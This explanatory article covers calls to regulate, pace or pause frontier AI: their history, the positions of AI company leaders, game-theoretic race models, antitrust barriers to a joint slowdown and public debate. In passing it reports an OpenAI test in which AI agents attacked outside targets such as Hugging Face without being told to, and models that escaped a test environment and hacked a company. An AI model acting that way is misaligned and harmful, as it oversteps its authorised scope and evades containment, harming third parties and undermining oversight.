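# Calls for AI Regulation, Public Debate and Slower Development

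## The demands and their history

Calls to regulate or slow artificial intelligence (AI) are public requests to governments or AI companies for limits on how people develop the technology. Scientists and engineers have made such requests since at least 2000. The requests became much more frequent in 2023, and in 2026 staff and chief executives of the companies that build the most capable systems joined in. They range from more open discussion of the dangers to a legal ban on building machines that outthink people. Someone who supports one request may well oppose another, so it matters which one a person signed.

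A few terms recur throughout the debate. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest level of general ability yet reached. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. *Compute* is the computing work used to train or run a model, counted in arithmetic operations. Regulators are interested in compute because large amounts of it require specialised chips, which are easier to find and count than ideas. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. *Superintelligence* is AI that exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Older writing tends to use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the range of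 tasks a person can.

*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then speed up the next round. The worry is that most of the acceleration may arrive late. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with the danger, explained why with some simple arithmetic. Suppose AI does its share of the research almost instantly, so that people are the bottleneck. If people still have to do half the work, research can go at most twice as fast as before. If they do a tenth, the limit is ten times, and if they do a hundredth, a hundred times. A company could therefore automate half its research, notice a fairly modest gain, and then find the pace running away as it automates the rest. (Real gains would be smaller, since experiments also take computing time.)

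### Six demands, from mildest to strongest

1. Discuss the risks openly. Scientists, companies and officials talk about the dangers in public and pay for research into them. Nobody has to stop doing anything.
2. Disclose the risks. Developers publish their safety plans and report what goes wrong. Anthropic took this position around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. More than 16 companies had promised to follow safety plans, and Anthropic wanted governments to make openness about those plans compulsory.
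3. Test models before use. Outside examiners check a model for dangerous abilities before the public gets it. Anthropic went this far in June 2026, calling for binding audits of frontier models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported. The call accompanied *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay in which Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, complained that AI moves far faster than political institutions do.
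4. Slow development. The current word for this is *pacing*: limiting how fast frontier capabilities rise without halting development.
5. Pause development. A *pause* halts the training or improvement of frontier models for a set time or until some condition holds.
6. Prohibit superintelligence. Nobody may build it, at least until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

Few people support all of these demands. US Senator Bernie Sanders comes close. He is pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI, which Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described as the more extreme alternative to what the companies propose. Amodei supports the demands up to a slowdown but opposes stopping or pausing, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI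 first and that the benefits are large, and he believes careful developers can make it safe. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Others accept a demand but object to the people making it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, and wanted regulation to change the incentives. But Karpf would not accept an industry that polices itself, led by the company currently winning the race. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly endorsed several of Amodei's ideas for legislation but called the safety standard that Anthropic holds up for others to match "woefully inadequate".

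The last two demands are also not strictly ordered, since a person could reasonably support a ban on superintelligence but reject a pause. The ban would leave existing models alone and let companies train new ones that fell short of superintelligence. A pause would stop all frontier training, including that of models nobody thinks are superintelligent.

### Early calls, 2000 to 2017

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early call, and one of the most drastic, in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, 2000). The article covered genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He expected computers with human-level processing power by about 2030. All three fields frightened him because their products could replicate themselves and because the dangerous ingredient was knowledge, which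 anyone can copy, rather than a material like uranium, which has to be mined.

Joy proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", after considering two alternatives. He thought that people who left Earth would probably take their problems along, and that defensive shields would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. His model for relinquishment was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. Treaties on biological and chemical weapons later built on that decision.

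Joy acknowledged that the weak point was *verification*, which means checking from outside whether a company or country keeps to an agreed limit. Inspectors could tell military nuclear work from civilian work reasonably well, and nuclear tests give off radioactivity that instruments can measure. The new technologies had neither advantage. Joy argued that the more closely the forbidden work resembles the permitted work, the harder it is to verify that people have given it up. He foresaw a need for inspections on an unprecedented scale, new legal protection for trade secrets, and scientists willing to blow the whistle even if it hurt them personally. His last demand was the mildest, an "immediate hope" for a much larger discussion among people from many backgrounds.

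The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil answered within months in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He argued that these technologies were coming regardless, and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment.

Sotala and Yampolskiy found that by 2014 most writers on the subject were closer to Kurzweil's position than to Joy's. The proposals they collected already covered much of the present debate. One was to set up review boards like those that vet medical experiments at universities. Another was to create a US federal board with the power to forbid research that put human survival at undue risk. A third was a treaty obliging states to regulate research, or suspend it temporarily, once a body of experts agreed there was reason for concern. Sotala and Yampolskiy broadly favoured regulation, mainly because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible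 outcomes. They rejected relinquishment because they could find no case in which people had permanently given up a technology with so many uses. They also doubted that regulation would come soon, because most academics did not yet take the threat seriously.

The survey includes the idea of "differential intellectual progress", in which society would arrange for safety research to stay ahead of research that makes AI more capable. The idea looks more important now than it probably did then, because AI executives began making a similar case for pacing twelve years later.

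The subject reached newspaper readers the same year, when Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in The Independent. They argued that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and possibly the last, and that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the danger. They asked readers to consider what could be done now to improve the chances of a good outcome. They did not call for AI research to be slowed or regulated, and the University of Cambridge (2014) accurately described the piece as a call for more research. The headline attributed its question to Hawking alone.

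Musk went further in July 2017, when he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a rare case in which governments should regulate before harm occurs, because waiting for a disaster would be too late. He suggested that officials start by learning what the technology could do. His demands fell somewhere between disclosure and testing, and he did not mention a halt.

### The three statements of 2023 to 2025

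In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The pause would not have applied to existing systems or most AI research, though people often left this out when they summarised the letter as a call to pause AI. Musk and Russell both signed. No leading laboratory paused, no government imposed a moratorium, and Musk launched xAI the same year.

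Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. The statement was easy for them to sign because it proposed no measure against the danger. Amodei, at least, did not support the March letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing down had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria.

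The strongest demand came in October 2025, again from the Future of Life Institute. Its statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies today's models, were among the signatories. Russell, who also signed, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

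### What AI company employees asked for in July 2026

The campaign widened in early 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) drew endorsements from the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, and from groups such as Pause AI that already wanted a halt. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), the public petition for the declaration, presents it as a demand to put ordinary people at the centre of AI development and links it to complaints about surveillance, energy bills and children's safety. Such broad support is politically useful, but it is weak evidence that the supporters agree on any one measure.

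The employees' statement of July 2026 was much narrower. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 people who work at frontier AI companies, asked only that Washington back work with other countries on ways, both technical and political, to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and the signatories argue that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society might want to buy time, they say, but competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together.

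The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to use it yet. Stan (2026), reporting the first day's count of names in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stated explicitly that the letter did not call for a stop, or even for slowing down yet. The article's headline, that insiders had asked Washington "for a way to slow AI down", is correct but easy to misremember as a request to slow down.

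The statement carried weight because of who signed it. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Stan noted that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it as companies. The signatories' opinions varied widely, though. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, was more measured. He wanted it to be common knowledge that coordination might become necessary, and hoped that laboratories would begin designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Counting Schulman as a supporter of slower AI would misreport his position, since he was asking for preparation rather than a slowdown.

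### Amodei's September essay and the replies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei went further than the July statement, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons for having changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident during testing at OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) attacked outside targets that nobody had told them to attack, including the software-sharing site Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He also said that slowing the pace does not mean halting training or technical progress.

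His plan has three steps. The first is to place *embedded evaluators*, outside inspectors with roughly the access of an employee, in every frontier company. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Banking offers a precedent, since regulators sometimes station supervisors inside banks. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to this step.

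In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally awkward for competitors, so governments would have to help. In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments where possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Amodei did not insist on the order, and he expected some steps to be much harder than others.

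The step Anthropic took on its own does not slow AI development. Inspectors make a later promise to slow down believable, but the limits on speed come in the second step, which requires the other companies to take part.

Their leaders answered the same day, and Berkowitz recorded the times. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and about an hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path and that the details needed working through.

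These endorsements differ quite a bit. Musk's three words don't commit him to any specific step. Hassabis backed the direction but didn't commit to anything else. Altman went furthest. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, he said he would commit to outside oversight like Anthropic's and would have "more to share soon". He had already said in late July that developers might need to slow down a little voluntarily.

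The headline announcing that the most powerful CEOs had "hit the brakes" was an overstatement, as was Berkowitz's closing line that industry moguls had vowed to limit themselves. They had only agreed in public that slowing down was a good idea. Berkowitz warned readers to wait and see whether the companies could agree on what "slow" means. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, although Berkowitz wrote that he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. The four men also did not speak for the whole industry, which was openly divided within days, as ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported.

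In November, Amodei outlined a US law based on the plan, with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit so that no company reaches full recursive self-improvement, and would provide for pacing frontier AI development as a whole. By then, outside evaluators had begun work with Anthropic, and the White House had recommended similar steps to the industry in a voluntary accord.

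### Team Human

The largest popular campaign of the autumn started from the executives' words. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks the public to sign a short statement that AI is outpacing our ability to control it, with a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety, which ran the 2023 extinction statement, has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

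The plan printed below the statement goes much further. Team Human wants governments to track and guard the specialised chips that frontier AI depends on, and to restrict how and when companies build new systems. It wants the United States, China and other major nations to slow down together, under a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also supports the October 2025 demand that nobody build smarter-than-human AI until scientists and the public agree. People who sign the statement endorse the slowdown, but they may not have read about this prohibition.

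Team Human's campaign advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers combined, led by the YouTube presenter Mark Rober with 83 million. That figure measures the audience the campaign can reach, not the number of people who have signed, and it counts people more than once if they follow several of the creators. Team Human also says the heads of "all four leading AI companies" are calling for a slowdown, which is accurate for Amodei and Altman but overstates the other two's positions. The creators signed for different reasons. The maker of the channel Joseph's Machines pointed to the July incident, in which AI models escaped a test environment and hacked a real company. Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation, and Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment.

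## Why developers say they cannot slow down alone

The main argument for outside rules is that incentives discourage any one company from slowing down. It would lose sales, recruits and perhaps its lead, while everyone, including the rivals that kept going, would share the safety benefits. The staff who signed the July 2026 statement cited this pressure, and Anthropic had already made the same point as a company. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which the Anthropic Institute said it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The institute argued that a pause by one company would only change who was in front, and could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up.

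According to Felstead, the evaluation group METR found that the length of software tasks AI can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if one company stopped improving its models for six months while its rivals continued, their models could handle tasks nearly three times as long as its own could.

### Two versions of the dilemma

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each slow down or race. Each company that slows makes the world safer, which adds 2 points to both companies' scores. The company that slows also loses 3 points whatever the other does, because it either loses customers to a racing rival or gives up the chance to take some from a slow one. Each cell gives A's points first, then B's.

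| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose companies A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each chooses to race or slow down. If B slows, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −1 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 0 when they could have had 1. Trust doesn't solve this, because A would race even if it were certain that B would slow. A regulator could solve it by fining each company that races 2 points. Racing would then yield 0 if the other company slows and −2 if it races, compared with 1 and −1 for slowing, so both companies would do better by slowing.

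Now suppose that a company loses only 1 point by slowing when the other company slows too, because neither falls behind and neither is very keen to overtake a careful rival. Amodei seems to have something like this in mind when he writes that coordinated pacing would provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
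| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A now prefers to slow if B slows, and to race if B races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It is stable for both companies to slow or for both to race, so they can get stuck in a race that neither wants. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 2*p*, so A should slow whenever *p* is above one half. An inspector who raises A's confidence from 40% to 60% can therefore move A from racing to slowing without imposing a fine.

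So companies in a prisoner's dilemma need a binding rule, while trustworthy information may be enough in an assurance game. But the trust required can be very high. If A loses 9 points by slowing alone, instead of 3, it has to be 87.5% sure that B will slow too. Coordination is harder still with more companies. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said that America was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). If one of five labs benefits from slowing only when all four rivals slow too, and it is 80% sure of each one independently, the chance that all four will slow is 41%.

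It's hard to tell whether the companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's conditional promise fits an assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also call for everyone to slow down, since it gains when its rivals do. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused to join the push for pacing, citing liability and competition. Even in an assurance game, one major company that would race regardless is enough to remove the others' reason to slow down. This suggests that information alone won't be enough, even if most of the companies are sincere.

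Both tables are also based on the assumption that slowing alone makes the world somewhat safer, which some people inside the companies doubt. Fortune (2026) quoted a departing Anthropic researcher who wrote that staff there were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. If every company believes this about itself, each will think that slowing alone is dangerous as well as expensive, even though at most one can be more responsible than all its rivals.

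### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), modeled caution as a sliding scale rather than a simple choice between slowing and racing. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team gives up as much speed as it adds in caution.

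The risk to everybody then depends only on how cautious the winner was. If the winning team chose *s* = 0.7, there is a 70% chance of a safe outcome and a 30% chance of disaster. A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

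How careful the teams are depends on what they know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, they all choose *s* = *μ*/(*ne*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1).
- If everyone knows everything, the leading team chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the runner-up. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake.

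In each case *s* stops at 1. With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More enmity always makes disaster more likely. More teams usually do too, because each team has less chance of winning by being careful and more rivals to fear. There are small exceptions when enmity is very low. At *e* = 0.1, if teams know only their own capability, adding a third team lowers the risk from 39% to 38%, because the best of three teams tends to be more capable than the best of two and so has more room to be cautious.

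The risk also depends heavily on *μ*, which measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. If *μ* rises from 1 to 4, the risk for two bitter rivals with full information falls from 67% to 23%, because the leader is usually far enough ahead to be careful.

The most surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a little less caution would win the race, while a team that knows it is just behind can see exactly how much caution to give up. The paper's summary, that more knowledge brings more danger, is a bit too simple, since full knowledge is sometimes safer than partial knowledge, as the table shows for *e* = 0.5.

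This is only a weak argument against putting inspectors inside AI companies, because the harmful knowledge in the model is about capability. In an assurance game, it helps to know whether a rival is keeping its promises, and an inspector could confirm that a company was following its safety plan without revealing how good its next AI model was. Companies also already know a lot about each other's capability. Baasch described laboratories overtaking one another on some benchmark every week.

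Several of the model's assumptions fit real companies badly:

- There is one race with one winner. Real companies release a series of models, copy each other, and may reach dangerous abilities within months of each other.
- Only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality a trailing company can have a serious accident too. Amodei wrote that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.
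- Safety always costs speed. Some safety work makes a model more reliable and easier to sell, which weakens the dilemma.
- Capability is fixed before the race starts. A real leader's products and published research help its rivals catch up.
- Everyone agrees on the odds. A company whose leaders think the danger is exaggerated will cut corners that the model's teams would not.
- Nobody outside can intervene. The model has no regulators or courts, and the teams can't make binding agreements.

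I would therefore not read the percentages as forecasts.

 

The direction of the effects is more trustworthy. The formula for full knowledge implies that a leader can be cautious in proportion to its lead, which companies rarely mention. "We cannot slow down alone" is therefore too strong a claim for a company that is well ahead, since it can use part of its lead for safety without anyone's permission, but the claim becomes accurate once the lead has gone.

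### Competing on safety

Amodei has long argued that competition can also push companies towards safety, which he calls a race to the top. In November he explained that this means showing that a responsible practice works and letting market forces spread it, not building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His best example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

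In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company that slows loses 3 points and gets 2 back, so it would slow whatever its rival did if it also earned more than 1 point of goodwill. Goodwill could plausibly make up the difference for cheap measures. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI took less than a day to promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. But giving inspectors desks, badges and laptops costs very little compared with holding back a model. OpenAI's quick reply is therefore good evidence that safety practices can spread, but poor evidence that one company's slowdown could lead others to slow down too.

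Amodei admits that the strategy involves a tension, because a company has more influence on its rivals when it leads, but leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top. Amodei says the strategy still works when a company is behind, though less powerfully, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to insist on leading. The disagreement depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose in second place and how much its lead accelerates everyone else, and neither of them quantifies either effect.

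Mowshowitz also has a smaller worry about the recruitment story. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever practice they think it values, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about.

Competition can also lead a careful company to lower its standards. After Anthropic amended a core safety principle amid growing competition, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Khlaaf had other objections, including that Anthropic paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harms. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says it doesn't always.

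### Why an agreement to slow might be illegal

If companies can't slow down alone, they could agree to slow down together, but in the United States that might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause would take the form of a promise by competitors not to develop or release products.

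Felstead used a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how much the legal risk of pausing depends on the design. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a company whose model fails pauses work on it. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, and highest if the companies make a formal pact. As a middle option, each company could sign a separate contract with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible than a pact, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

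Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause among companies work, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an illegal agreement.

AI companies may not be able to defend themselves against an antitrust suit by citing safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never dealt with them. Even so, their lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government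 does not.

### The exemption and David Sacks's refusal

In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors talk about safety, Constantin reported. Governments would have to permit the discussions but would not need to join them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The narrow waiver could help companies build trust, which might be enough in an assurance game, but only permission to make a binding agreement would solve a prisoner's dilemma.

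An American waiver would not resolve the legal problem in Europe. Constantin noted that the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and that its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI czar until March 2026 and now heads his council of science and technology advisers, rejected the request almost immediately. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post in which he told the two companies that they were the frontier and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". He also told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability.

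He reasoned that safety is an ordinary duty of any company, which the market and the threat of lawsuits already enforce. He also called the fears about AI "a panic" in an interview for CBS News's *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In another interview, summarised in 华尔街见闻's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, he described Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly and accused companies of using safety to bargain with the government.

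Sacks has a point about cartels, because if two companies do dominate the frontier, an antitrust exemption would let them restrict output together and describe it as a safety measure. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust shield, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

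His alternative is weaker. Taken literally, "agree not to build it" recommends an agreement that the Sherman Act may forbid. If he meant that each company should decide separately, that is legal but leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place. Liability helps less than he suggests, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company with $500 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company expects to pay at most $5 billion. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability isn't enough on its own.

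Eight days after Amodei's essay, Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that four consumers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that the alleged harm was to paying subscribers. The allegation doesn't prove there was an agreement, and executives can endorse the same idea in public without making one. Even so, the lawsuit might lead a cautious lawyer to advise them to say less.

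Some options fall between a full antitrust exemption and no relief at all. Most of the antitrust experts who answered anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One contributor warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, before going ahead with a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thought companies had more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implied. An analysis in Lawfare suggested that Congress could create a safe harbour modelled on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information.

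These options suit joint research and shared warnings better than a limit on progress itself. OpenAI's leaders were still asking for such a limit at the end of November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards before each step up. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear, and the law could also provide the penalty needed to resolve the prisoner's dilemma. In June, he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law.

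## Public discussion as a safety measure

Congress is unlikely to limit AI development before voters and lawmakers have heard the reasons for doing so. Open discussion is the mildest of the six demands, but most of the others depend on it. Discussing a danger reduces it only if somebody then behaves differently, although people who call for discussion often take the reduction for granted. Behavior could change in four main ways.

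### How talk could change what people do

Public discussion can create *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows a fact and knows that everyone else knows it. Without it, a worried researcher may keep quiet because they think their colleagues aren't worried. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how such a silence can last or collapse. Suppose that in a group of 100 engineers, one will speak up unprompted, a second will speak up after one colleague has, a third after two, and so on up to 99. The first engineer speaks, the second follows, and eventually all 100 have spoken. But if the second engineer needs to hear from two colleagues instead of one, nobody follows the first. The second group appears content and the first alarmed, even though their opinions are almost the same.

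Schulman had this kind of effect in mind when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which let worried staff at rival companies see how many others shared their concerns. In an assurance game, that could give a company enough confidence in its rivals to slow down. It won't help if the people who discover each other's worries have no power over the schedule, or if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma instead. What people learn also matters, because knowledge of rivals' capabilities can increase the danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model.

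Discussion can also give voters a say over a risk that others impose on them. For this to work, voters have to hear about the risk, care enough to let it decide their vote, and find a candidate who would act on it. The winner then has to pass a law that companies obey. Finding a candidate looked difficult in the autumn of 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which 23% of American adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

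Outsiders can find mistakes in developers' safety claims if they have the skill and access to check them. In November 2026, METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in August and said the report understated how much the company's research was accelerating. Reviewers without inside access can check only what a company chooses to publish, and finding an error achieves little if nobody can make the company correct it.

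Employees can warn the public about dangers that outsiders cannot see. For a warning to work, they have to notice the danger, be able to bear the consequences of speaking, and convince people who cannot check their account. Someone with authority then has to act.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics argue, as a 2023 editorial in Nature did, that discussing extinction is harmful because it draws attention away from problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on public debate about risk, replied with the basic risk-management rule that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. That is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it leaves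 open whether the discussion crowds out other subjects.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

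The February study asked how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question mixed up likelihood with impact, so in May they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how much it would matter if it happened. In June they asked all three questions. The extinction headlines had these effects:

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
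|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
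| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

*P* is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, three or four would still pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

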